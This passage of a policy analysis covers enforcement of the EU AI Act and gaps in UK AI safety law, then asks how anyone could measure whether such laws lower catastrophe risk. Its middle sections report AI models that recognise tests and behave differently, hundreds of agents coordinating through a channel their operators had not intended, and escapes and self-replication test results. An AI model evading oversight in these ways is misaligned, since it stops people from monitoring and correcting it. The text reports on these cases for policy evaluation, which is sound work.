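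Legal requirements therefore have to apply mostly before a model is released. The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. A Chinese company that offers a frontier open-weight model in the EU must assess the model's risks, just as OpenAI must. A sensible assessment would test the model with its safeguards removed, because somebody will remove them after release. The developer could also give a few organisations access first and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared.

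UK and EU law has less influence over developers that don't care about the European market. A developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe has little to fear from a fine or an order to withdraw the model, and Europeans could still download the files from a website hosted elsewhere. Blocking these models would also hurt European companies, which use them to avoid depending on a few American suppliers.

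### How many people enforce the AI Act

In late July 2026, Stan reported that the AI Office's safety unit had 36 people, while a Commission official told Soares it had 38. Two months later, a New York Times investigation summarised by Uuk put the number at about 40. The whole Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office's safety and compliance teams together had 72 people in July. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to these two teams, the total would be 110.

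A small team can still be effective if it chooses carefully which companies to focus on. The Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in August. Dividing the 38 safety staff's time equally among 30 companies would give each company little more than one person, while concentrating on the five developers with the most capable models would give each seven or eight. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI recommended this kind of focus to Soares, and it seems right for systemic risk, because a few companies are responsible for most of it.

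Money alone may not solve the problem. Christoph points out that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and AI companies compete with regulators to hire them. AISI's technical team is well over twice the size of the EU's safety unit. But the EU and the UK belong to an international network that is developing shared methods for testing advanced AI, so the AI Office may not have to develop every test itself.

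National authorities have only a small role in regulating frontier models, but they will enforce most of the high-risk rules and many of the bans. The Act required member states to name their authorities by August 2025. P.Sol. reported that fourteen of the 27 had done so, which seems to be the most recent count. There is no published total for December 2026, but at least one country, Austria, had still not named an authority that month to enforce the ban on systems that make fake nudes.

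### Pressure on the Commission

Some critics think the Commission lacks the will to use its powers. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said after the summer's hacking incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. According to Uuk, he also argued that the Commission's working methods don't suit a fast-moving technology and that it had neglected liability for AI harms. Voss is an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and belongs to her party, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as ordinary opposition.

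The delay to the high-risk rules and pressure from the US government both give the critics some support. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. An American developer that expects its government to retaliate against the EU has more reason to resist an EU order.

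The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, responded to such doubts in the autumn by saying that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, and that well-designed regulation helps innovation because people adopt technology they trust. The Google fine is better evidence of the EU's willingness to enforce than her promise, because the Commission announced it despite the risk of retaliation. But the fine concerned a different law and a much older dispute, so it is little guide to how the Commission would treat a frontier AI model.

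Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape how the law is enforced for years. Four months have passed without formal proceedings against a developer. Christoph draws a more favourable comparison with the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened cases within months of that law applying to the largest platforms, but fined nobody in the first year. He argues that the platforms took their duties more seriously once the Commission began asking questions. The AI Office sent its first questions after three weeks, so it has not been slow by that standard. Formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter would be a stronger sign that it is willing to enforce the law, particularly if the US government objected.

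### Ten gaps in British law

The Commons committee's report of 18 November 2026 listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The committee had heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who left over safety concerns, from four large developers, and from AISI and government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

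The government usually takes up to two months to reply to a report of this kind, so a formal answer may not come before January 2027. The closest to one is Prime Minister Andy Burnham's remarks to senior MPs on 30 November, published as a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham proposed four principles: human control of AI at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Together with earlier statements, these answer some of the committee's points.

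| Gap the committee identified | The government's answer so far |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harm and risk | No thresholds proposed |
| 2. No legal power to obtain access to models | AISI keeps its voluntary access; the cyber bill might allow some inspections |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Burnham wants independent experts to check developers, perhaps from inside their laboratories |
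| 4. Weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models | Burnham wants people to be able to detect a fault and intervene; no specific rule |
| 5. No evidence of safety required before release | Ministers have told companies not to release what they can't control; no legal duty |
| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | Burnham wants rapid reporting; ministers are considering how to include AI in the cyber bill's scheme |
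| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | The government rejected an emergency "kill switch" in September |
| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open weights | Burnham wants developers to keep models away from bad actors; no specific rule |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | No new law proposed |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | No specific answer |

The government has gone furthest on incident reporting, where a bill is before Parliament. Burnham's support for independent verification could also become important, but it is only a principle and gives inspectors no right to enter a laboratory. The government and the committee disagree on the power to halt a dangerous model.

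Existing liability law may offer more than the committee's wording suggests. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, found that businesses could already be liable for harm caused by AI in a range of situations, even if the harm was unintentional (Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). Doctors and lawyers, for example, must still use reasonable care and skill when they rely on AI. Such liability helps a patient who can identify a careless doctor more than it helps a company attacked by someone using an unknown model.

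The committee does not think any single measure would be enough. Its proposals include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, narrower rules for known risks, rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

### The case for voluntary cooperation

The government mainly argues that Britain is too small to control a technology that others develop. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reproduces a Cabinet Office spokesperson's remarks to BBC News that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Cooperation at least lets AISI examine some models before release and persuade developers to fix faults, and a developer that feared punishment might show AISI less.

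This argument is strong against a rule so costly that developers would leave Britain, but much weaker against a duty to report serious incidents, which a Californian company could fulfil with an email. It also does not fully answer the case for a kill switch. If a faulty model were damaging British hospital systems, switching it off in Britain would protect the hospitals even if people abroad kept using it.

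The committee's best reply is that voluntary cooperation works well when AISI and the developer want the same fault fixed, as in AISI's tests of ChatGPT and Claude, but the public most needs protection when the two disagree. If AISI found that a model could help an amateur attack a power company, and the developer believed its safeguards were good enough, the developer could still release the model under the voluntary arrangement.

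Developers also choose what to disclose. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. A company may have good reasons to keep such evidence from competitors, but a regulator with legal powers could read it in confidence.

Ministers have not ruled out legislation. In September, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to ask them whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

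By 30 November the government sounded more worried. Burnham said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. AISI had also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He said even people at the leading laboratories had told him intervention was necessary. Their support weakens the argument that any binding rule would drive developers away, although a company may support rules in general and still oppose a specific rule that would delay its next model.

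### The bill to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in the UK. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace or get around human authorities, whereas the term usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Pinsent Masons reports that breaking the ban would be a crime, with possible fines or imprisonment, and that the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill.

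More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham in support, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. But bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help, and ministers have said this one is not the "right approach". They are instead exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

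A British ban would bind Google DeepMind's London laboratories but not a company in California. Sobel's bill partly addresses this problem by including a duty to seek a global agreement, and Britain would be better placed to ask other countries for a ban if it had accepted one itself. Ministers could reply that Britain would lose expertise and influence if it drove its own laboratories away.

A second difficulty is that a prosecutor would have to prove that a system could overpower the authorities, and the clearest proof would be the system doing so, when it would be too late to prevent it. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting earlier steps towards superintelligence. That makes sense, but the same steps may produce a better tool for medical research, so the line between permitted and forbidden work would determine how much useful work the ban prevented.

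Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wants a much broader law. Its report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for protections that cover the whole AI supply chain and a single AI regulator with the power to enforce them. This proposal would do more to help someone denied a flat by a biased system than to protect against a foreign laboratory losing control of a model.

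### Which limits could a new law remove?

Ranked from the easiest to remove with a new law to the most dependent on international agreement, the limits are:

1. **Missing British powers.** Parliament could require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and give AISI a right to test models that companies offer in Britain. No other country would have to agree.
2. **The AI Act's uncertainty about testing.** One amendment could settle when a developer's duties begin, at least for companies that sell in the EU or plan to.
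3. **Too few staff.** This takes money more than legislation, and a long search for people with the right skills.
4. **Open-weight releases.** The EU and the UK can set conditions for developers that want their customers. Only an agreement that included China and the United States could cover most of the others, and it could not recall the copies already in circulation.
5. **Models that foreign companies build and use at home.** European law hardly touches these, so control depends almost entirely on the governments of the countries where the developers work.

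Political will is not on the list because no law can supply it, though every item depends on it.

Some governments have begun to work on the last two. Uuk reports that Finland and Norway are leading an initiative, backed by 20 other countries and the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body could warn governments about a dangerous model but could not stop a developer from using it. In 2027, Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. Burnham wants a deal there that keeps AI working for humanity's benefit, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham will need the support of the US president, who has called AI's existential risks a "hoax".

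## Can anyone tell whether the law lowers the risk of a catastrophe?

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so researchers cannot judge a law by comparing the number of catastrophes before and after it. To find out whether the AI Act or British testing lowers this risk, they have to measure something that happens more often and show that it is connected to such a catastrophe.

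### What quiet years can rule out

Suppose catastrophes happen at random, at a constant average rate of r a year. The probability of none in T years is exp(−rT). By the usual 95% standard, a quiet spell rules out any rate that would have made it less than 5% likely. Setting exp(−rT) to 0.05 gives rT ≈ 3, so the highest rate still compatible with the record is

r ≈ 3 ÷ T.

Five years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of 0.6 catastrophes a year. Ruling out a rate above 0.01 a year would take about 300 years without one.

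Years without a catastrophe are equally weak evidence of whether a law works. As with the hospital's AI dosing system, halving a yearly risk of 2% hardly changes the chance of five years without one. A record with no catastrophes would have to last about 300 years to be 20 times as likely with the law as without it. A single catastrophe within the five years wouldn't settle the matter either, since it would be only about twice as likely under a useless law as under one that halved the risk.

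Some industries can gather experience faster than frontier AI developers. Three hundred nuclear reactors running for one year provide 300 reactor-years. Ten companies developing frontier AI would need 30 years to accumulate 300 developer-years, and by then the models would be very different from today's.

The calculation also assumes a constant risk, which is implausible for AI. If the risk is rising, a government that takes comfort from a few years without a catastrophe could badly underestimate the danger in the years that follow. Suppose the rate starts at 0.001 catastrophes a year and doubles every year. There is a 97% chance of no catastrophe in the first five years, but a 63% chance of at least one in the next five.

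### Near misses

A substitute measure can help to judge a law if the measure predicts harm and the law could change it. In aviation, near misses meet both conditions. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots but not those at other airlines.

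Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots who report breaking a rule unintentionally usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names before it shares the lesson. Flying has become much safer since then. Better instruments and training also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so an evaluator can detect a change in them sooner. Suppose AI models escape their developers' control 50 times a year and one escape in 1,000 ends in catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then about 5% a year. If a rule cuts escapes to 25 a year, chance could not easily explain the drop, even after one year. Confirming that the risk of catastrophe had also fallen, from 5% to 2.5% a year, would take about 120 years by the same standard as before. But using escapes to estimate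 the risk assumes that one in 1,000 still ends in catastrophe. If newer models are twice as likely to cause a catastrophe once they escape, halving the number of escapes leaves the risk unchanged.

There were several near misses involving AI in the summer of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) described a case in which hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel their operators had not intended.

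The minister said that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented these incidents. If so, a law requiring both could reduce escapes. But Narayan also said that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' security standards, so a law that only repeated those standards would do little to protect other organisations.

The statement covered an incident at AISI itself. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. A company that expects a fine may be less open. The EU's serious-incident rules also focus on actual damage, so an escape that hurts nobody may not count. Britain could avoid both problems, since the Cabinet Office is still working out how organisations should report near misses. Aviation's example suggests Britain should protect those who report promptly, penalise those who conceal incidents,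 and share the lessons among competing laboratories.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI wanted to find out whether a model could break into a well-designed network with no deliberately planted weaknesses (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

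| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected it to hold for much longer. A model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

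The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the designers had turned off an important Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. However, a human expert working with the model might have done better than the model alone, which AISI did not test.

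A different evaluator reached a milder conclusion about one of the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently discover and exploit serious weaknesses, but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The difference may come from how the two tests were set up, since "hardened" has no standard meaning. Neither result is a reliable estimate of the success rate against a real bank.

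Advances in AI capability do seem to give some warning of harm. In September, as Martin reported, software makers were issuing security patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By the end of November, Burnham was telling MPs that reports of AI-assisted attacks had risen sharply. Harm may have followed capability by a few months, although organisations may also have become better at noticing when attackers use AI.

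These tests are much less useful for judging the law. Neither the AI Act nor British law limits how capable a model may be, so even a very successful law could leave the results unchanged. A test that every old model fails and every new one passes also doesn't show the trend. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, warns that some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Regulators might therefore mistake a model's changed behaviour for a lack of ability.

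The tests can still reduce risk by prompting other people to act. On the day the results came out, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which calls on organisations to respond and describes the progress of frontier models as changing the "risk calculus" for all of them.

### The strength of safeguards

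AISI tests a model's safeguards by timing how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works for many forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's. AISI had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

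A law could plausibly improve this measure, because a fine can influence how much effort a developer puts into safeguards. In AISI's data, that effort mattered most. More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The measure is also expressed in hours of expert time, so an evaluator could compare companies or years.

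The link with harm is less certain. AISI cautions that a jailbroken model's answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. One of its studies tested people as well as models, and found that non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment, compared with a group who had only the internet. This suggests that keeping such answers from novices has some value, although a feasible plan is still a long way from a weapon.

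Safeguards on the leading models may only delay misuse. AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, anyone can cheaply remove its refusals. The delay is useful if defenders use it to fix weaknesses.

### Stronger safeguards, higher risk?

Safeguards and capability can rise together, and the net effect then depends on the target. OpenAI reports in *path to astra* that its model Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of attempts that get through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

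A rough calculation multiplies that share by the model's success rate once it agrees to help. For easier targets, Irregular measured success rates of 94% for Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra in simulated network attacks. For harder targets, Zero Energy gives 0% for Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

| Target | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easier simulated networks | 41% × 94% ≈ 39% | 8.5% × 100% = 8.5% |
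| Zero Energy | 41% × 0% = 0% | 8.5% × 100% = 8.5% |

On these figures, the newer model is much less dangerous to a poorly defended company and more dangerous to a well-defended one. But the percentages come from tests that were not designed to be combined, and an attacker can try more than once. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer noticed and closed the account.

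The same logic applies to a law. A simple model of misuse is

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 serious attacks a year, 1% succeed and each success causes £10 million in losses. A new rule then halves the chance of success, while better AI agents let each criminal run three attacks at once.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected damage a year |
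|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1% | £100 million |
| New rule only | 1,000 | 0.5% | £50 million |
| Better AI only | 3,000 | 1% | £300 million |
| Both | 3,000 | 0.5% | £150 million |

Damage rises by half, so a newspaper could fairly report that attacks had become worse since the rule. Yet the rule prevents £150 million of damage a year, three times as much as it would have prevented without the better AI. If one successful attack in 10,000 turns into a catastrophe, the yearly risk of one rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, instead of to 0.3% without the rule. Nobody could see these differences in the record of catastrophes.

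Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of this trend. If attempted attacks grew at that pace, a rule that halved their chance of success would offset only five months of growth. This is only an illustration, because task length doesn't measure the number of attacks, but it suggests that a safety requirement will fall behind unless regulators keep raising it. The minister warned of the same danger but gave no measurements of safeguards, so his statement can't show whether safeguards or attackers are ahead.

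### Stolen models and slow responses

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of good security, partly because a competent thief would try to leave no trace. Paying professional testers to attempt a theft and recording the time and money they needed would provide better evidence. A law could require such tests, and the AI Office has already asked developers how they prevent theft.

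However, the score must reflect what current attackers can do. The models' goal in Zero Energy was to take over a fictional company's protected research network, which is close to what a thief would attempt at an AI laboratory. A laboratory whose defences stayed the same between April and December became easier to rob, even if it passed its whole security checklist in both months.

The time needed to contain an incident is a better measure of the likely damage than of the chance that an incident starts. In the fastest run Constantin reports, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in 5 hours and 18 minutes. A company with 24 hours to notify its regulator, as in Britain's cyber bill, could meet that deadline long after such an attack had finished. If an escaped agent and each of its copies could replicate once an hour, there would be 32 agents to stop after five hours and 1,024 after ten. Models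 are not known to be able to do this in real conditions, but by summer 2025 the best ones succeeded at over 60% of AISI's simplified self-replication tasks, up from under 5% in early 2023.

Regulators could use unannounced drills to measure how quickly a company can contain an AI agent, as fire inspectors do with evacuations. A law can require staff training, monitoring and a reliable way to cut an agent's access, all of which would shorten containment time. Companies would also get better at the drill itself, so regulators would have to change the scenario each year.

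### Safety cases and audits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For biological misuse, a developer might argue that its model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that safeguards would stop a novice from getting it. Each claim needs evidence that a critic can challenge. Suppose a developer relies on three layers of protection and each misses one attack in ten. One attack in 1,000 gets through if the layers fail independently, but one in ten does if the same attacks get past all three. In a good safety case, the developer has to defend the assumption that the layers fail independently, which a list of three passed tests would leave hidden.

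In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the writers of the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, largely because everyone assumed the aircraft was already safe. A law can easily increase the number of safety cases, but whether they predict accidents depends on how hard somebody tries to prove them wrong.

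Independent auditors could assess whether the law lowers the risk of a catastrophe, but the practice is undeveloped. Bengio and colleagues find no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their safety frameworks, and no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release. They also point out that finding no faults does not show that the risk is low, because testers with limited time or access often miss faults.

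A regulator could estimate how many faults auditors miss by having some planted. If a developer secretly weakens 20 safeguards in a test copy and the auditor finds 15, the auditor's detection rate is 75%. If the auditor also finds six genuine faults, there were probably about eight, so about two remain undetected. Real faults may well be harder to find than planted ones, in which case this estimate is too low. It would still be more informative than a certificate and would give lawmakers a reason to prefer one kind of audit to another.

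### Forecasts

Forecasting is the only one of these measures that estimates the risk of a catastrophe directly. Forecasters could also compare the chance of a catastrophe by 2035 if the AI Office enforces the Code of Practice strictly with the chance if it doesn't. Giving every forecaster the same two scenarios would improve on the survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which each expert imagined different policies. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts answers over several rounds, and they can revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons.

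Forecasts of the risk of catastrophe are very hard to check. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 0.1% and another at 5%, five years without a catastrophe are only 1.3 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second, so they would be weak evidence for the lower figure. Organisers can give more weight to forecasters who do well on questions that are settled soon, such as how many escapes developers will report next year, but that skill may not carry over to unprecedented events. AISI has tested more frontier models than almost any other body, and it was still surprised by how quickly models compromised its hardest test network.

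A law can also change experts' forecasts without changing the risk, because they may be reassured just by the law's existence. Experts should have to name a step by which the law would lower the risk, so that others can check whether that step happens.

### Acting without proof

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities improve faster than evidence about their risks emerges. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to those risks.

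The case for acting early rests on the size of the possible loss. A law that costs £1 billion a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. By the standard used above, it would take about 3,000 years of catastrophe records to confirm a fall from 1% to 0.9%. A government that insisted on such proof would reject the law even if its benefits far exceeded its cost. Parliament can also repeal the law if it proves mistaken, but waiting risks irreversible harm, such as a pandemic.

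Sceptics reply that this reasoning could justify almost any restriction if its supporters may assume a large enough disaster and a small enough reduction in its probability, and that no evidence could prove them wrong. The financial costs are more certain, and the law could also reduce safety. Martin quotes a senior NCSC official, Dave Chismon, who argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. A rule that made models refuse more cyber questions could hold back the hospital's security team while criminals used an open-weight model. In that case the law would raise the risk instead of lowering it by 0.1 percentage points. The £1 billion might also prevent more harm if the government spent it on replacing old computer systems.

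EU law takes a position between these two. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that an EU measure must be suitable (at least minimally effective), necessary (no gentler measure would work equally well) and balanced (its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit). Regulators have some discretion where the evidence is complex. However, the paper finds that there is no settled method for deciding when a compulsory test of an AI model is proportionate, so much still depends on the regulator's judgement.

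The sceptics are right that an invented probability can't justify an expensive rule. Their objection is much weaker against near-miss reports, timed attacks on safeguards and containment drills, which cost little compared with developing a frontier model and produce some of the missing evidence. Keeping a widely used model off the market for months costs far more, so a regulator should first have a specific finding about the model, such as a jailbreak that its developer can't fix.

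## How could an evaluation detect an effect?

Wrongful rejections by hiring software, unlike catastrophes, happen often enough for researchers to count. The EU's high-risk rules for this software do not apply until 2 December 2027, so researchers still have almost a year to record what happens without them. They cannot collect that baseline once the rules apply, and it is already too late to collect one for the bans that took effect in February 2025.

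### One duty and one harm

"Does the AI Act work?" is too broad a question to test. The high-risk rules alone include duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and some duties may help while others do nothing. An evaluation could test something narrower, such as whether the duty to detect and correct bias reduces the number of people whom CV-sorting software rejects because of their ethnicity. A rejection counts as wrongful here if the software would have accepted the same person with a different ethnic background.

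The next step is to write down how the duty could lead to fewer rejections. British officials call this a theory of change, and the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Monitoring and evaluation plans* (2025) treats it as a normal part of a good evaluation. For hiring software, it might look like this:

| Link in the chain | What researchers could record |
|---|---|
| The supplier tests its CV sorter for bias | Dates and results of the tests |
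| It finds a bias and retrains the software | Differences between versions |
| Employers switch to the new version | Which version each employer uses, and since when |
| The software wrongly rejects fewer people | Results of matched test applications |
| Fewer people miss an interview because of their ethnicity | Interview invitations from a sample of employers |

Records of each step between the legal duty and interview invitations help to explain the result. If the software improves but interview invitations do not, recruiters may be ignoring its scores. If the software improves at suppliers that never tested for bias, the duty probably wasn't the reason.

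### Matched test applications

To make a matched pair, researchers write two CVs with equivalent qualifications and change only a detail that suggests ethnicity, such as the name. They submit both and record whether the software rejects one and accepts the other. They can repeat this thousands of times with different jobs and CVs to estimate how often applicants miss the shortlist because of their name.

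Researchers could send the matched pairs to real employers or directly to the software. Applying to real employers shows what applicants experience, but the researchers would not know whether a person or a program had made the decision, and they would waste recruiters' time. Direct tests isolate the software and are cheap to repeat, but they need the cooperation of a supplier, an employer or a regulator. It seems best to use direct tests as the main measure and a smaller number of applications to real employers as a check. Matched pairs do not detect every fault, because a program that misreads an unusual page layout may reject both applicants, however good they are.

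A measure further from the software would be much less sensitive. In *Evaluating the Wellbeing Impacts of the Online Safety Act*, written for Ofcom, MacLennan and Little (2024) doubted that an evaluator could find a statistically significant change in children's wellbeing and attribute it to the Act. One reason is that online safety accounts for only a small part of how children feel about their lives. Unemployment among ethnic minorities would likewise be a poor measure of the AI Act's effect, because it depends on the economy, schools and much else, and a fairer CV sorter would hardly change it.

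### Starting before suppliers prepare

The baseline must begin well before December 2027 because providers may fix their systems early. The Omnibus makes early fixes easier. It confirms that providers of high-risk systems can lawfully process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias before the main rules apply, and it extends this permission to organisations that use the systems.

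Suppose the software wrongly rejects 100 people a month in early 2027, 85 in November after some suppliers have prepared, and 80 once the rules apply. Harm has fallen by 20%, but a study that began in November would find a fall of only about 6%, and the law would appear to have had very little effect. Monthly tests from early 2027 would show the whole decline.

Researchers also need a fair sample of products. If suppliers volunteer, the careful ones will probably be overrepresented. The Commission has to set up a database of high-risk systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *EU AI Act AI Office responsibilities infographic*, 2024), and researchers could choose products from it at random. But the database is not due until mid-to-late 2027, which is too late for most of the baseline. Until then, researchers could ask a random sample of large employers which software they use.

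### How many test applications?

The number of wrongful rejections will vary by chance from one period to the next. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore needs roughly

events in the first period = 7.84 × (1 + 1/r) ÷ (ln r)²,

where r is the later number of events divided by the earlier number and ln is the natural logarithm. The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices. One is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the assumed size. The other is a 5% two-sided test, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a rise or a fall when nothing has changed. For a 20% fall, r is 0.8, so the study needs

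7.84 × (1 + 1/0.8) ÷ (ln 0.8)² ≈ 350 events.

Difference-in-differences needs more events because it uses four counts instead of two, and each count adds random variation. If both groups start with the same expected number of events and the comparison group does not change, the formula is the same except that 3 replaces the first 1 in the brackets.

| Fall to detect | Before-and-after: events in the first period | Difference-in-differences: events per group and period, before any fall |
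|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 2,900 |
| 20% | 350 | 670 |
| 50% | 50 | 80 |

Both formulas assume independent Poisson counts, meaning that events happen at random, at a steady average rate, and that one event does not make another more or less likely.

If the software rejects only the minority applicant in 5% of test pairs, an evaluation needs 7,000 pairs in each period to observe 350 such rejections. A difference-in-differences design needs 13,400 pairs in each group and period, or 53,600 altogether. That many pairs is feasible when testing software directly, but hardly when sending applications to real employers.

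Even these figures are optimistic, because some software scores the same CV slightly differently each time. Suppose that in 10,000 pairs such software rejects only the minority applicant 500 times and only the majority applicant 200 times. Bias then accounts for about 300 of the 500 rejections, and random variation for the rest. Reducing the bias by 20% lowers the 500 to 440, a fall of only 12%. Even if the random variation stays the same, researchers would need about 20,500 pairs in each period to detect that fall, rather than 7,000.

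The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a product's faults affect every employer that uses it. If researchers submit 50 pairs to each product and results from the same product have a correlation of 0.1, they need 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as many pairs. That raises the total from 7,000 pairs to 41,300, spread over 826 products, and there may not be that many CV sorters on sale in the EU. Testing the same products in both periods would solve much of this problem, because the effects of any faults that stayed the same would cancel out.

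### When Britain is a poor comparison

Britain seems the obvious comparison for the EU because it has similar employers, many of the same software suppliers and no rules for high-risk AI, but the shared suppliers can invalidate the comparison.

Suppose a supplier retrains its CV sorter to comply with the AI Act and releases the new version everywhere. Wrongful rejections fall by 20% in both places, from 1,000 to 800. The estimated effect is

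(800 − 1,000) − (800 − 1,000) = 0.

The law has prevented 400 wrongful rejections, but the comparison gives an estimate of zero. A larger sample would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

Comparing the EU with Britain can also overstate the effect of an EU law, because a supplier might stop selling a badly biased product in the EU and find new customers for it in Britain. If wrongful rejections fall from 1,000 to 900 in the EU and rise from 1,000 to 1,100 in Britain, subtracting Britain's change from the EU's gives a reduction of 200, although the combined total is still 2,000.

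There is a cheap way to check for a shared product, which is to submit the same test CVs to the EU and British versions on the same day, before and after the rules apply. If the scores match both times, customers in both places are probably using the same software, and Britain cannot stand in for an EU without the law. Researchers then need to compare something other than countries:

| Comparison | How it could work | Main weakness |
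|---|---|---|
| Products | Compare CV sorters that the rules cover with older ones that are exempt | Newer products may be better anyway |
| Providers | Compare suppliers that sell in the EU with suppliers that do not | The two groups may have different customers and standards |
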